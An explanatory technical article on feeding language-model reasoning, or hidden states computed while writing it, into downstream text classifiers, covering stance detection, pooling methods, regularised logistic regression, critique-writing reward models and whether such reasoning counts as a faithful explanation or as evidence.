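# Language-model reasoning as input to text classifiers, and whether that reasoning counts as evidence

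## Text classifiers, hidden states and written reasoning

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam and not spam. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can classify text itself if asked to name the category. It can also write reasoning about the text for a separate classifier to take as input. *Chain-of-Thought Embeddings for Stance Detection on Social Media* (Gatto, Sharif and Preum, 2023) describes such a system for Twitter posts. Other versions give the classifier the numbers that the language model computed while writing the reasoning, instead of the words.

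The language model's reasoning may be neither the reason for the classifier's label nor a finding about whoever wrote the post, though it is easy to take it for either because it is in plain English. Understanding why requires some knowledge of how the model and the classifier work, and one invented example can show most of that.

### A post about a climate summit

Suppose that someone posts this on social media:

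> Wonderful summit, everyone. Two weeks of talks and a firm promise to talk again next year. The glaciers must be so relieved.

The task is to decide whether the author is for or against climate action, meaning measures to limit climate change. This is a form of stance detection, which Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, define as determining from a text whether its author is in favour of, against or neutral towards a given target. They distinguish stance from sentiment, which is how positive or negative the language is. For example, a tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane Republican candidate is positive about Bush, but a reader can infer that its author is against Donald Trump, whom it never mentions.

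The summit post is awkward in the same way. Its words are positive but its tone is scornful, and it scorns the summit rather than climate action. Recognising the sarcasm isn't enough to determine the post's stance. *DeepStance at SemEval-2016 Task 6* (2016) gives the example "It has been such a cold April, so much for global warming", whose author most likely does not believe in global warming. The summit post has a similar dry tone but seems to take the opposite stance, since it complains that the delegates did too little. Still, nothing in its three sentences rules out a sceptic making fun of people who worry about glaciers. This discussion assumes that human readers labelled it "for".

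The target is climate action rather than climate change because it is unclear what being "in favour of climate change" would mean. Gatto and colleagues found this confusion in their language model's output.

### How a text classifier works

The categories are called labels, and here there are two, "for" and "against". Real datasets often have a third for texts that don't indicate either position. Programmers usually build classifiers with supervised learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit examples that people have already labelled, but they can also write the rules by hand.

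Before it can do that, the text has to become numbers. A feature vector is a list of numbers that each record some property of the text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, work through a short film review with six features. It has three positive words, two negative words, one "no" and three first- or second-person pronouns. It has no exclamation mark, and the logarithm of its length is 4.19. So the feature vector is x = [3, 2, 1, 3, 0, 4.19]. The classifier holds one weight per feature, here w = [2.5, −5.0, −1.2, 0.5, 2.0, 0.7], and a constant b = 0.1. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds everything up:

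z = w · x + b = 0.833

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), then turns this sum into a probability of 0.70, so the classifier labels the review positive.

Training searches for good weights. The program starts with arbitrary weights, compares its probabilities with the human labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct label. For the review above, the penalty is about 0.36 if the correct label is "positive" and about 1.20 if it is "negative". This method, logistic regression, is about the simplest classifier in common use, and it is often the only step between a language model's vectors and the predicted label.

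Such a classifier receives only the vector, not the text. If the features are counts of positive and negative words, the vector for the summit post includes "wonderful" and "relieved" but loses the sarcasm. The classifier can also use anything the vector does contain, even if it is irrelevant to the question. Modern systems mostly take the vector from a neural network instead of using hand-picked features, and nobody decides in advance what each number in it records.

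A classifier can do well on its own training examples by memorising their quirks, so researchers split the data. They fit the weights on a training set, choose settings on a development set, and report performance on a test set used for neither. The correct answers in all these sets are human judgements, often called gold labels. Mohammad and colleagues ordered their tweets by date and used the first 70% for training and the last 30% for testing. At least eight people judged each tweet, and the researchers kept a label only where at least 60% of the judges agreed.

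Accuracy, the share of test examples that a classifier labels correctly, can be misleading when one label is rare. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a million tweets, of which 100 are about a pie company. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" would be 99.99% accurate but useless for finding those 100. Researchers therefore often report F1, which combines precision P (the share of items given a label that should have it) and recall R (the share of items that should have the label that the classifier finds) as 2PR / (P + R).

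### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. A token is a word or part of a word. The model's software splits the summit post into tokens, looks up each token's index number, and replaces each number with an embedding, a vector learned for that token during training.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, usually have between 12 and 96 or more layers, according to Jurafsky and Martin. Each layer takes in one vector per token and puts out one vector of the same length per token. A hidden state is the vector that one layer puts out at one token position. A post of 40 tokens in a model with 32 layers therefore yields 1,280 hidden states, each a list of perhaps a thousand numbers or more.

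What makes these vectors more than a dictionary entry for each token is attention, the step in which a layer mixes information across positions. In simplified form, the output at position i is a weighted sum of the vectors at that position and the ones before it:

a_i = Σ α_ij x_j, for all j ≤ i

The layer computes the weights α_ij by scoring how well the vector at position j matches the vector at position i, then scaling the scores so that they add up to 1. The full version first multiplies the vectors by matrices learned in training, and computes several such sums in parallel. A small feedforward network then processes each position separately, and the layer adds the results to the incoming vector. Layer by layer, the vector for "relieved" can take on information from "glaciers", "promise" and "wonderful".

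The condition j ≤ i means that information flows only from left to right. The hidden state at "Wonderful" cannot reflect the glaciers, because they come later, while the one at the last token can depend on the whole post. People who need a single vector for a whole text therefore often use the hidden state at its last token, which is called final-token pooling. At the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, the hidden state depends only on the prompt, but at the last token of the model's reasoning it can also depend on every word of that reasoning.

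To generate each token, the model converts the final layer's hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one. It appends that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer sequence, stopping when it produces a special token that marks the end of the response. Jurafsky and Martin explain that, depending on a setting called temperature, the model may pick the most probable token or a slightly less probable one, so the same prompt can yield different reasoning on different runs.

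### Instruction tuning and chain of thought

A model that has only learned to predict text from the web does not reliably do what people ask. Jurafsky and Martin show an early model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. It replied with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", which is likely to appear near such a request but doesn't answer it. Instruction tuning is further training that fixes this. Developers collect many instructions with suitable responses and train the model to predict each response, token by token, given the instruction. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) describes an early version, in which researchers rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions, using ten hand-written templates for each. They held back whole groups of tasks to test whether the model would follow instructions for tasks it had not trained on. An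 instruction-tuned model can take the summit post, a question about it and a request for reasons, then give reasons and a label and stop, as a user expects.

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model for its reasons before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, defined a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps in natural language that lead to the final output. They wrote a few worked examples by hand, each with a question, the steps and the answer, and put them before the new question for the model to imitate. A simple request can also prompt a model to write the steps, such as "Let's think step by step", the phrase given in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). Developers have trained many current models to write such steps by default, without examples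 or a request.

For the summit post, an instruction-tuned model might write:

> The praise is sarcastic. The writer mocks delegates who agreed only to meet again, and the line about glaciers implies that the ice is melting and the summit did too little. Someone who complains of too little action wants more, so the verdict is "for".

The generating model is the model that reads the post and writes about it. Its free-text reasoning is the rationale, and the label it states is the verdict. The downstream classifier is trained separately. It takes the rationale, or a vector derived from it, and outputs the final label, which can differ from the verdict.

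With x for the post and its prompt, r for the rationale and v for the verdict, the generating model draws r and v from

p(r, v | x) = p(r | x) · p(v | x, r)

The last factor contains both x and r. When the model writes the verdict "for", it can attend to the rationale, the post, or both. So the model may write the rationale first without using it to reach the verdict.

### Four uses of one rationale

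People put a text like the one above to four quite different uses, and each has its own standard of success.

Chain-of-thought prompting was first used to help a model reach its own answer. Wei and colleagues reasoned that written steps let a model break a problem into parts and use more computation on problems with more parts. Once the model has written "sarcastic", every later position can attend to that word. A rationale succeeds in this use if the generating model's verdicts are right more often with it than without it. The same rationale may still add nothing for a downstream classifier that could already get the label from the post.

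A rationale can also serve as input to another classifier. Gatto and colleagues asked a language model for reasoning with its verdict in square brackets, then passed the reasoning to a second, smaller language model that they had trained to output the stance. They did this partly because the reasoning can be sound even when the verdict is wrong, so a trained classifier might still be able to use it. The measure of success is the score on the test set. A better score does not make the rationale an explanation, since the second model's output may have depended on the rationale's length, or on the word "for", rather than on its argument.

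An explanation has to get the cause right. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "explanation" to mean an account of why and how a model produced a particular output, and warns that a rationale can persuade a reader without being one. A rationale is faithful to the degree that it describes the real cause. Wei and colleagues had earlier called the chain of thought "an interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but added that fully characterising the computations behind an answer remained an open question. With a downstream classifier there are two decisions to explain, the language model's verdict and the classifier's final label, and the rationale is written before the classifier runs. Even a perfectly faithful rationale can be poor evidence about the post's author, because the real cause may be a bad rule, such as labelling every post that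 mentions glaciers "for".

Evidence about the text or its author has to make some claim about them more likely to be true. Anyone can check the claim "The praise is sarcastic" by rereading the post. Even the gold label is of limited help in checking "Wants more of it", which is a claim about the author, because Mohammad and colleagues asked their annotators what one could infer about the tweeter from the tweet, and nobody asked the tweeters. The generating model has the same three sentences as the annotators did. It may add background knowledge, for example that the previous summit also ended with a promise of more talks, which would bear on how to read the joke if it were true. If the model also wrote in its rationale that the author had marched for a carbon tax, that sentence might move the model towards "for" and help the downstream classifier, but nothing in the post would support it.

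## How a rationale becomes a feature vector

Rationales vary in length, but logistic regression needs the same number of inputs for every text. The basic design therefore uses final-token pooling, which keeps only the hidden state at the last token of the rationale.

### From a post to a label

The notation changes slightly from the formula for rationales and verdicts. From here on, I is the instruction, such as "Is the author for or against climate action? Explain your reasoning", x is the text alone, r is the rationale and v is the feature vector. The procedure has four steps:

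1. Join I and x to form a prompt of N tokens.
2. Sample a rationale r from p(r | I, x). Call its length G tokens.
3. Run the generating model over I, x and r together, and take the hidden state at the last position in a chosen layer ℓ: v = h_ℓ(N + G).
4. Do the same for every labelled text, then fit a logistic regression that turns v into a probability: p = σ(w · v + b).

Only w and b change during training, and the generating model stays as it was.

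Hidden states can be saved while the model writes or, as in step 3, computed in a separate run afterward. *Answer is All You Need* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) saves them during generation. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) generates all the text first, then runs the model once over the prompt and output, recording states just before the reasoning, at several points within it and at its last token. Both methods give the same vectors, apart from rounding, because later tokens can't alter earlier hidden states. The separate run also provides the state at the last generated token, which generation can miss because the model stops once it has picked that token, without processing it. *Rotate2Think* (2026) also runs the model again after generation, but averages the final-layer states over the whole reasoning.

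The last position can attend to everything before it, so v may carry information from the post that the rationale leaves out. For example, the rationale about the summit post doesn't mention the "two weeks of talks", but v could still reflect them. A high test score therefore does not show that the classifier used the reasoning.

### Why the weights need a penalty

In Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. Someone with 300 labelled posts would therefore have to set 4,097 values (w and b) from 300 examples. The usual way to make this workable is to minimise

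L(w, b) = −Σ [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)] + ‖w‖² / (2γ)

where p_i = σ(w · v_i + b), and y_i is 1 if the gold label of post i is "for" and 0 if it is "against". The sum is the loss from the film-review example, added up over all the posts. The last term penalises large weights, and a smaller γ makes that penalty stronger. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) gives an equivalent formula, with γ = 1, for a classifier that predicts from a last-token hidden state which of two numbers is larger.

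Without the last term, the problem has too many solutions. Requiring a particular score w · v_i + b for each post gives 300 equations in 4,097 unknowns. Unless one of the vectors is an exact linear combination of the others, some w and b will satisfy all of them. The classifier could therefore fit the gold labels perfectly, but it could fit labels chosen by coin flips just as well, so its accuracy on the training posts doesn't indicate how accurate it will be on new ones.

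If some w and b separate the two groups, the loss has no minimum, because doubling w and b always lowers it. Suppose v is a single number, −1 for one "against" post and 1 for one "for" post. With b = 0, the loss is 2 log(1 + e^(−w)), which keeps falling as w grows, while the probabilities approach 0 and 1. Adding w²/2 to the loss gives it a minimum at w ≈ 0.67. The classifier then gives the "for" post a probability of 0.66, which is more sensible after only two examples.

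The penalty also settles which of the many possible directions w takes. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to w is zero, so

w = γ Σ (y_i − p_i) v_i

The weight vector is a sum of the training vectors, in which the posts that the classifier fits worst count most. A direction gets no weight if none of the training vectors has a component along it. The classifier can still learn misleading patterns from the training set. For example, if nearly all the posts about glaciers are labeled "for", it can use the topic of glaciers to predict "for".

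Programmers usually pick γ by comparing scores on the development set. They must also choose the scale of the inputs. A number that ranges from −50 to 50 can change the score with a tiny weight, while one that ranges from −0.1 to 0.1 needs a large weight, and so incurs a large penalty, even if it is more informative. Programmers therefore often rescale the numbers to the same spread first. With a suitable penalty, the method can work on very little data. *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (2024) applies it with only tens of examples and no written reasoning.

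### Six ways to pool hidden states

Peng and colleagues compared several places to read a vector from other than the last token of the rationale, because they wanted vectors that would group texts according to a question. "I love cats" and "I love dogs" should be close together if the question is "Do they love animals?" but not if it is "What animals do they love?" Only the question changes, so the researchers reasoned that the vector should represent the model's answer.

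They defined five ways to combine the generating model's own hidden states in a layer ℓ, and a sixth that uses another model:

| Method | Vector |
|---|---|
| Average over the prompt | Σ h_ℓ(i) / (N − 1), for i from 1 to N − 1 |
| Average over the generation | Σ h_ℓ(N + j) / (G + 1), for j from 0 to G |
| First-generation state | h_ℓ(N) |
| Last-generation state | h_ℓ(N + G) |
| Average over all | Σ h_ℓ(i) / (N + G), for i from 1 to N + G |
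| Re-encoding | Σ E(r_k) / m, for m sampled answers r_1 to r_m |

Despite its name, the "first-generation state" is at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. It is therefore the same as the prompt-end state, and no written reasoning could have influenced it. The average over the generation includes this state, but the average over the prompt does not. The last-generation state is the vector v of the basic design.

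In re-encoding, E is a separate embedding model, trained to give similar texts similar vectors. It receives the answer but not the original text, so anything the answer omits is lost. There are also versions in between, such as *Think Then Embed* (2025), which deals with images as well as text. There, one model writes the reasoning and another encodes it together with the original input.

Peng and colleagues tested the methods on three tasks, none of which involved training a classifier. The first used messages from bank customers. Two messages might share an intent but differ in emotion, so the distance between their vectors had to change with the question. The second used 2,758 pairs of sentences that were similar under one question and different under another. The third was to group New York Times articles by topic and then by location.

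With the chat version of Llama 2 7B, averaging the hidden states over the generated text consistently beat averaging them over the prompt, and averaging over both together did not help. Re-encoding beat all five direct methods, and sampling more answers improved it further. Leaving out the hidden states for filler in the generated text, such as "Based on the input provided", helped slightly.

The ranking changed after the researchers trained a model to give very short answers. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on about 200,000 questions about paragraphs, removing common words such as "the" from the answers, which reduced the average answer length to 2.89. In this model, called InBedder, the first-generation state was the best choice by a wide margin. It averaged 58.8 on the three tasks, compared with 41.8 for the chat model with re-encoding. Training on the same answers with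 the common words left in gave 52.5.

A likely reason is that a model trained this way has to compute its answer before it generates the first token. When InBedder was asked who had pleaded not guilty in a story about the banker Frank Quattrone, its most probable first tokens included "Fran" and "former". A chat model that opens with "Based on the input provided" can compute its answer later.

These results are limited evidence about reasoning because Peng and colleagues told the chat models to keep their answers short, and capped them at 40 tokens, or 3 for InBedder. They therefore compared the states before and after a brief answer rather than a chain of thought. The advantage was also limited to tasks that depended on a question. On four general tasks, such as finding duplicate questions, the embedding model they used for re-encoding scored 60.4 when it read the original texts, compared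 with 59.5 for InBedder and 49.5 for the chat model with re-encoding.

### Mean pooling and last-token pooling

A more recent comparison looked at the choice between an average and a single token. Roth, Rappensperger and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings via Prompt Engineering*, took final-layer hidden states from two small models and measured how well they sorted texts into clusters, averaging over 21 English datasets. The models wrote nothing. The researchers also put different prompts around the text, with these results (clustering accuracy, in %):

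| Prompt | Llama-3.2-1B, mean | Llama-3.2-1B, last token | Qwen3-0.6B, mean | Qwen3-0.6B, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 33.2 | 39.8 | 28.9 |
| The sentence "means in one word" | 46.1 | 43.2 | 38.3 | 26.9 |
| The same, "after thinking step by step" | 44.6 | 42.8 | 38.2 | 24.3 |
| The sentence "belongs to the following cluster" | 45.3 | 46.8 | 38.6 | 30.7 |
| "Which cluster would you assign" it to? | 43.4 | 30.8 | 37.5 | 24.8 |

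Without a prompt, mean pooling scores more than ten points higher than last-token pooling in both models. The last hidden state has to help predict the next word, which could be almost anything after a complete sentence. If the next word should name a cluster, that state has to hold information about the cluster. This would explain why the cluster prompt raises the last-token score by 13.6 points in Llama but hardly changes the mean-pooling score, since most of the mean comes from the same words as before.

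The one-word prompt is less reliable, adding ten points in Llama but subtracting two in the small Qwen model. Model size seems to matter, since the cluster prompt lifted last-token pooling from 28.3 to 46.3 in the four-billion-parameter Qwen. Telling the small models that they had thought step by step, when they had written no steps, helped neither of them.

The programmer could use the same trick with a rationale by adding "In one word, the author's stance is" after r and taking the hidden state there. That might gather the relevant information in one vector, but it would also prompt the model to classify the text. If the vector mainly holds the model's answer, the downstream classifier has little other information with which to correct it.

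Training narrows the gap between the two kinds of pooling. Roth and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to give similar vectors to differently worded versions of a sentence, after which last-token pooling scored 53.9% and mean pooling 52.7%. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) reports that the two methods scored within 0.01 F1 of each other on two datasets when used with a trained classifier. A classifier can learn to ignore irrelevant directions in a vector, whereas clustering methods generally treat all directions alike, so the large gaps in the table may overstate how much the choice of pooling matters for logistic regression. None of these experiments pooled over a written rationale, so they don't show which method is better for one.

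### Choosing the token and the layer

"The last token" can mean the final token of the rationale's text, such as a full stop, or the special marker that ends the model's turn. The hidden states at these two positions can draw on nearly the same text, but the model uses them for different predictions. Roth and colleagues tried adding an end-of-sequence marker and using its hidden state, and in Llama-3.2-1B accuracy fell to 23.4%, ten percentage points below the result with the ordinary last token. They mention that the Qwen3 Embedding models use such a marker, but the developers trained those models to do so. The poor result may not apply to the end-of-turn marker in a chat model, because instruction tuning normally places that marker after every response.

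A length limit can also cut a rationale off mid-sentence. If the rationale for the summit post stops at "The writer mocks", the last hidden state mostly carries information for predicting who the writer mocks, and it cannot reflect the later sentence about wanting more action. If the model also tends to write longer rationales about ambiguous posts, most of the truncated rationales will be about those posts, and the classifier could learn to associate truncation with ambiguity.

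The summit rationale ends by stating its verdict, "for". A vector taken just after that word may hold little more than the verdict, which is a form of label leakage. Cutting the final clause removes the explicit verdict, but the vector then comes from an earlier point in the text. The programmer has to apply the same rule in training and in use. Software that processes several texts at once pads the shorter ones with empty tokens, which the programmer has to exclude.

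The choice of layer matters because the final layer's output goes directly into predicting the next token, while earlier layers may represent the text in a way that suits classification better. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, avoided choosing a single token or layer. They combined the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens within each layer, then combined the layers. Their simplest version took fixed averages or maxima. Another learned how much weight to give each state X_i:

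s_i = tanh(u · X_i), α = softmax(s), v = Σ α_i X_i

Here u is a learned vector, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The most complex version used attention and had about 35 million trainable parameters. On ToxicChat, a dataset of 10,166 chatbot prompts labelled for toxicity, fixed pooling with Llama-3.2-3B reached an F1 of 73.5%, the learned weights 80.5% and the attention version 84.5%. All three versions used every layer, so the gains came from combining the states more flexibly.

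A method with millions of parameters would be hard to fit well with a few hundred examples. Trying every layer separately is less demanding, but a model with 32 layers, three candidate positions and five values of γ gives 480 combinations, and the best score among them on a small development set will be partly due to chance.

### Several rationales and what they cost

Since the rationale can vary between runs, so can v, and sometimes the label. Setting the temperature to zero makes the output largely repeatable, but it doesn't make that one rationale a good one. The alternative is to sample m rationales and average their vectors, as in re-encoding. For a linear classifier,

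w · (Σ v_k / m) + b = Σ (w · v_k + b) / m

so averaging the vectors gives the same score as averaging the separate scores. Averaging the probabilities gives a slightly different result because the sigmoid is curved.

Generating the rationales takes most of the computation. Peng and colleagues note that the prompt average and the first-generation state need only one run of the model, whereas the other methods require it to generate text token by token. *TTE-Flash* (2026) reports an average reasoning length of about 300 tokens in its evaluation data. At that length, generating one rationale for each of 500 posts would take 150,000 steps, compared with 500 runs for the prompt-end states. Five rationales per post would take 750,000 steps. Fitting the logistic regression takes little computation by comparison, and the programmer can save the vectors and reuse them.

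Several newer methods reduce this computation by generating less text. *TTE-Flash* replaces the reasoning with 1 to 32 learned vectors. *Think When Needed* (2026) describes a system that decides for each input whether to reason, which cut the number of reasoning tokens by up to half. *LLM2Vec-Gen* (2026) trains special tokens to represent the response a model would have given, without generating it. These methods can leave no rationale to read, although the vectors in *LLM2Vec-Gen* can be decoded into text.

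Producing a vector from a rationale takes more computation than embedding the post directly, so the rationale vector should have to outperform a plain embedding of the post. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) compared ten leading language models with 26 embedding models on 37 tasks, and the embedding models did better on classification. The language models gave their answers as text, however, so the comparison tested something closer to their verdicts than to vectors made from their rationales.

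### Reward models that write a critique first

So far the generating model has stayed fixed while a small classifier learned to use its hidden states. Developers can also train both models, and reward models are the best-developed examples. A reward model scores chatbot responses, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot to write responses people prefer. The reward model is usually a language model with its next-token output replaced by a head, a small layer that converts a hidden state into one number.

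The training data are pairs of responses to the same request, with a label for the better one. If q is the request, y⁺ the preferred response, y⁻ the other one and R the reward, then training minimises

−log σ(R(q, y⁺) − R(q, y⁻))

Reward-model training is typically logistic regression on the difference between two responses' scores. An ordinary reward model computes the score R from a request q and a response y without writing anything first. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) had the model first write a critique c of the response, and the head then computed R(q, y, c). The request and response correspond to the text x in the basic pipeline, the critique to the rationale, and the head to the downstream classifier.

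The researchers trained the model in three stages. First it learned to imitate critiques from a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. It then wrote its own critiques of all the training responses, and these replaced the larger model's critiques. Finally, they added the head and trained the whole model on the preference loss plus λ times the loss for predicting the critique's tokens. This changed the hidden states to make the score easier to compute, which cannot happen in the basic pipeline.

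The second stage was important because accuracy dropped significantly at both model sizes when the head learned from the larger model's critiques but used the smaller model's in operation. The same mismatch would arise in the basic pipeline if someone trained the classifier on one model's rationales and then ran it on another's.

On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 response pairs, the critique-writing models chose the better response more often than ordinary reward models did, by 4.65 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 at 70 billion. Some of this gain may come from the training data rather than from writing a critique before scoring, because the critique-writing models also learned from the 405-billion-parameter model's explanations, while the ordinary ones had only its preference labels.

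In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed the need for a larger teacher by having the model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, write its own critiques. It wrote ten critiques of each response, each with a score from 1 to 10. The researchers kept only pairs in which the preferred response had the higher average score, and trained the model on refined versions of the critiques. They also added a special token after the critique and computed the reward at that token, so it is clear which token counts as the last.

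Trained on the same preference data, an ordinary reward model scored 86.4% on RewardBench, a reimplementation of Ankner and colleagues' method scored 87.6%, and the paper's own method scored 89.6% or 90.5%, depending on how the critiques were refined. The critiques did not help on easy chat questions, where the ordinary model already scored 98.3%, but accuracy on safety questions rose from 83.8% to more than 94%. Some of the advantage may come from dropping doubtful pairs from the training data, since results were worse when those pairs were kept.

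A critique can also make the score less accurate. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on responses combined with critiques from a separate model. Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised accuracy on reasoning questions from 71.8% to 85.3% for a reward model built on the base version of a 35-billion-parameter model. When the reward model was built on Command R, a version with further training, accuracy on the same questions fell from 90.3% to 87.1%, though it rose on trick questions. Poor critiques from Llama 2 7B's chat version caused a larger drop, from 54.5% to 43.1%, in the smallest reward model's accuracy on reasoning questions. *Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026) describes a related problem in language models trained to produce embeddings, whose reasoning became empty, repetitive or incoherent during training and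 spoiled the embeddings. One purpose of keeping a critique-writing loss, as Ankner and colleagues did, is to help prevent a model from losing its ability to write.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, measured how much critique quality matters in a reward model for images, video and text. On 170 test pairs, accuracy was 75% without critiques, 85% when the model wrote its own after training on expanded versions of human comments, and 93% when the researchers supplied the human comments at test time. The 93% figure needs some caution because the annotators wrote their comments to justify their rankings, so a comment can give away the answer. In the 85% condition, the head had trained only on supplied critiques but had to use the model's own at test time, the kind of mismatch Ankner and colleagues warned about.

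Sampling several critiques and averaging the rewards has had small and mixed effects. Ankner and colleagues gained at most 0.70 percentage points on reasoning questions. Yu and colleagues averaged over 32 critiques and gained 0.5 or 0.9 points overall, using much more computation. Zhang and colleagues found that repeated sampling made their model worse, which they attributed to occasional inaccurate critiques.

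Other reward models have no separate head to act as a downstream classifier and use the generating model's own verdict. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes one that asks a language model whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward. The models in *EnGRICH* (2026) write a critique and then choose response A or B. Writing a critique does not guarantee an advantage over direct scoring in any of these designs. *Think Twice* (2025) compares published systems and reports that one critique-writing model scored 93.3 on RewardBench and 65.6 on another benchmark, RMB, while a model that scores directly got 95.1 and 70.5. Those systems also differ in their training data, so Yu and colleagues' comparison on shared data is better evidence about the effect of the critique.

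## When adding a rationale improves classification

To test whether rationales help, researchers can train one classifier on the texts alone and another on the same texts with rationales added, then compare their scores. They can also compare the classifier with the predictions of the model that wrote the rationales, since a classifier that does worse than those predictions is of little use. Gatto and colleagues made both comparisons for stance detection, in what they believed was the first study to embed chains of thought.

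ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, generated the rationales from a prompt with one worked example. Twitter-RoBERTa, a small language model trained on tweets, then took the rationales as input and output the label. This is a form of re-encoding, but the researchers also fine-tuned Twitter-RoBERTa on the stance labels, so training could change far more weights than a logistic regression has. One version of the classifier took only the tweet as input, another took only the rationale, and a third took both as a single input.

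One dataset, Tweet-Stance, has 2,620 training tweets and 1,249 test tweets that Mohammad and colleagues labelled, on Hillary Clinton, feminism, abortion, atheism and climate change. The other two come from the 2020 US presidential campaign, one about Joe Biden and one about Donald Trump, each with 875 training tweets and 375 test tweets. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the "in favour" and "against" labels for Tweet-Stance, and over those two labels and "neutral" for the others.

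| Source of the label | Tweet-Stance | Biden | Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's verdict, plain prompt | 51.6 | 62.0 | 67.1 |
| ChatGPT's verdict after reasoning | 70.2 | 50.6 | 76.2 |
| Classifier, tweet only | 69.0 | 73.9 | 79.1 |
| Classifier, ChatGPT rationale only | 75.7 | 71.3 | 81.5 |
| Classifier, tweet and ChatGPT rationale | 76.3 | 77.1 | 80.7 |
| Classifier, Llama 2 7B rationale only | 69.3 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
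| Classifier, tweet and Llama 2 7B rationale | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.4 |
| Classifier, Falcon-7b rationale only | 66.5 | 53.0 | 61.9 |
| Classifier, tweet and Falcon-7b rationale | 65.3 | 76.0 | 76.8 |

On Tweet-Stance, adding ChatGPT's rationales to the tweets raised F1 from 69.0 to 76.3, and the rationales alone did nearly as well. On the Biden tweets, the rationales alone did worse than the tweets alone, but the two together did better than either. On the Trump tweets, the best classifier used the rationales without the tweets. The Biden and Trump scores for the trained classifiers are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of up to 1.6 points, so gains of two or three points are rough estimates.

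Part of the gain on Tweet-Stance may have come from rationales naming the topic, rather than from their reasoning. The researchers trained one classifier for all five topics, and the tweet-only version received "only tweet information". If that left out the topic's name, the classifier had to infer from the tweet whether the stance was on feminism or Hillary Clinton, for example, and any rationale that named the topic would have helped. The Biden and Trump classifiers had one target each, and their gains were smaller.

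To see how the classifier improved on ChatGPT, the researchers looked at 175 test tweets that ChatGPT got wrong and the classifier, using both inputs, got right. ChatGPT had labelled 131 of them "neutral". Of the other 44, the researchers read the 20 that ChatGPT had labelled "against" when the gold label was "in favour". Nine of these were about topics other than climate change, and in all nine ChatGPT had misused the label rather than misread the tweet. One rationale placed the label "[NO]" in a sentence that described the text as against Jeb Bush and in favour of Hillary Clinton. The other 11 were about climate change, and most of those errors came from confusion over what it means to be "in favour" of it. Because the researchers selected only tweets that the classifier got right, the sample doesn't show how often it overruled a correct verdict.

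### Training the classifier on rationales

A classifier can correct verdicts without following any reasoning. Suppose that ChatGPT calls a tweet "neutral" whenever it is unsure, and that human annotators labelled most of those tweets "against". A classifier that received only the verdict could learn to replace "neutral" with "against". If p(y, v) is the share of texts with gold label y and verdict v, the best classifier of this kind picks the most common gold label for each verdict, and its accuracy is

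Σ_v max_y p(y, v) ≥ Σ_v p(y = v, v)

The right-hand side is the accuracy of the verdict itself, so with enough training examples, a downstream classifier should match or beat it even if the rest of the rationale is worthless. The 26.5-point advantage over ChatGPT on the Biden tweets is therefore less impressive than it looks, and the 3.2-point advantage over the tweet-only classifier is more informative.

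*Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers trained with rationales to classifiers trained without them. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one text supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "A man leans against a pay phone while reading a paper" supports "The man is standing and holding a newspaper". The researchers used 840 such pairs from the e-SNLI dataset and 750 health claims with medical evidence from the HealthFC dataset.

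Four language models wrote a one-sentence explanation for each example, and the researchers appended it to the input text. They fine-tuned four small encoders (models such as BERT and RoBERTa that turn text into vectors) on 80% of the examples and tested them on the rest. They also gave the same inputs to three larger language models without training them. The table shows the average change in accuracy from adding the explanations, in percentage points, for each kind of classifier.

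| Author of the explanations | Fine-tuned encoders, e-SNLI | Fine-tuned encoders, HealthFC | Untrained language models, e-SNLI | Untrained language models, HealthFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | +8.3 to +19.4 | +3.7 to +7.0 | −15.5 to −7.1 | −7.6 to +5.2 |
| People | about +29 | about +3 | about +15 | about −9 |

Dhaini and colleagues suggest that the encoders gained because they learned to use the explanations during training, while the explanations conflicted with the larger models' own reasoning. This can't fully account for the results, because human-written explanations helped the larger, untrained models considerably on e-SNLI, which means those models could use an explanation if it was good enough.

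The gains for the encoders probably overstate what a rationale would add in practice. The prompts gave the generating models the correct label and asked them not to hint at it, so some of the improvement may come from label leakage. The encoders also trained on only about 670 pairs from e-SNLI, whose source dataset has half a million examples, so they had plenty of room to improve.

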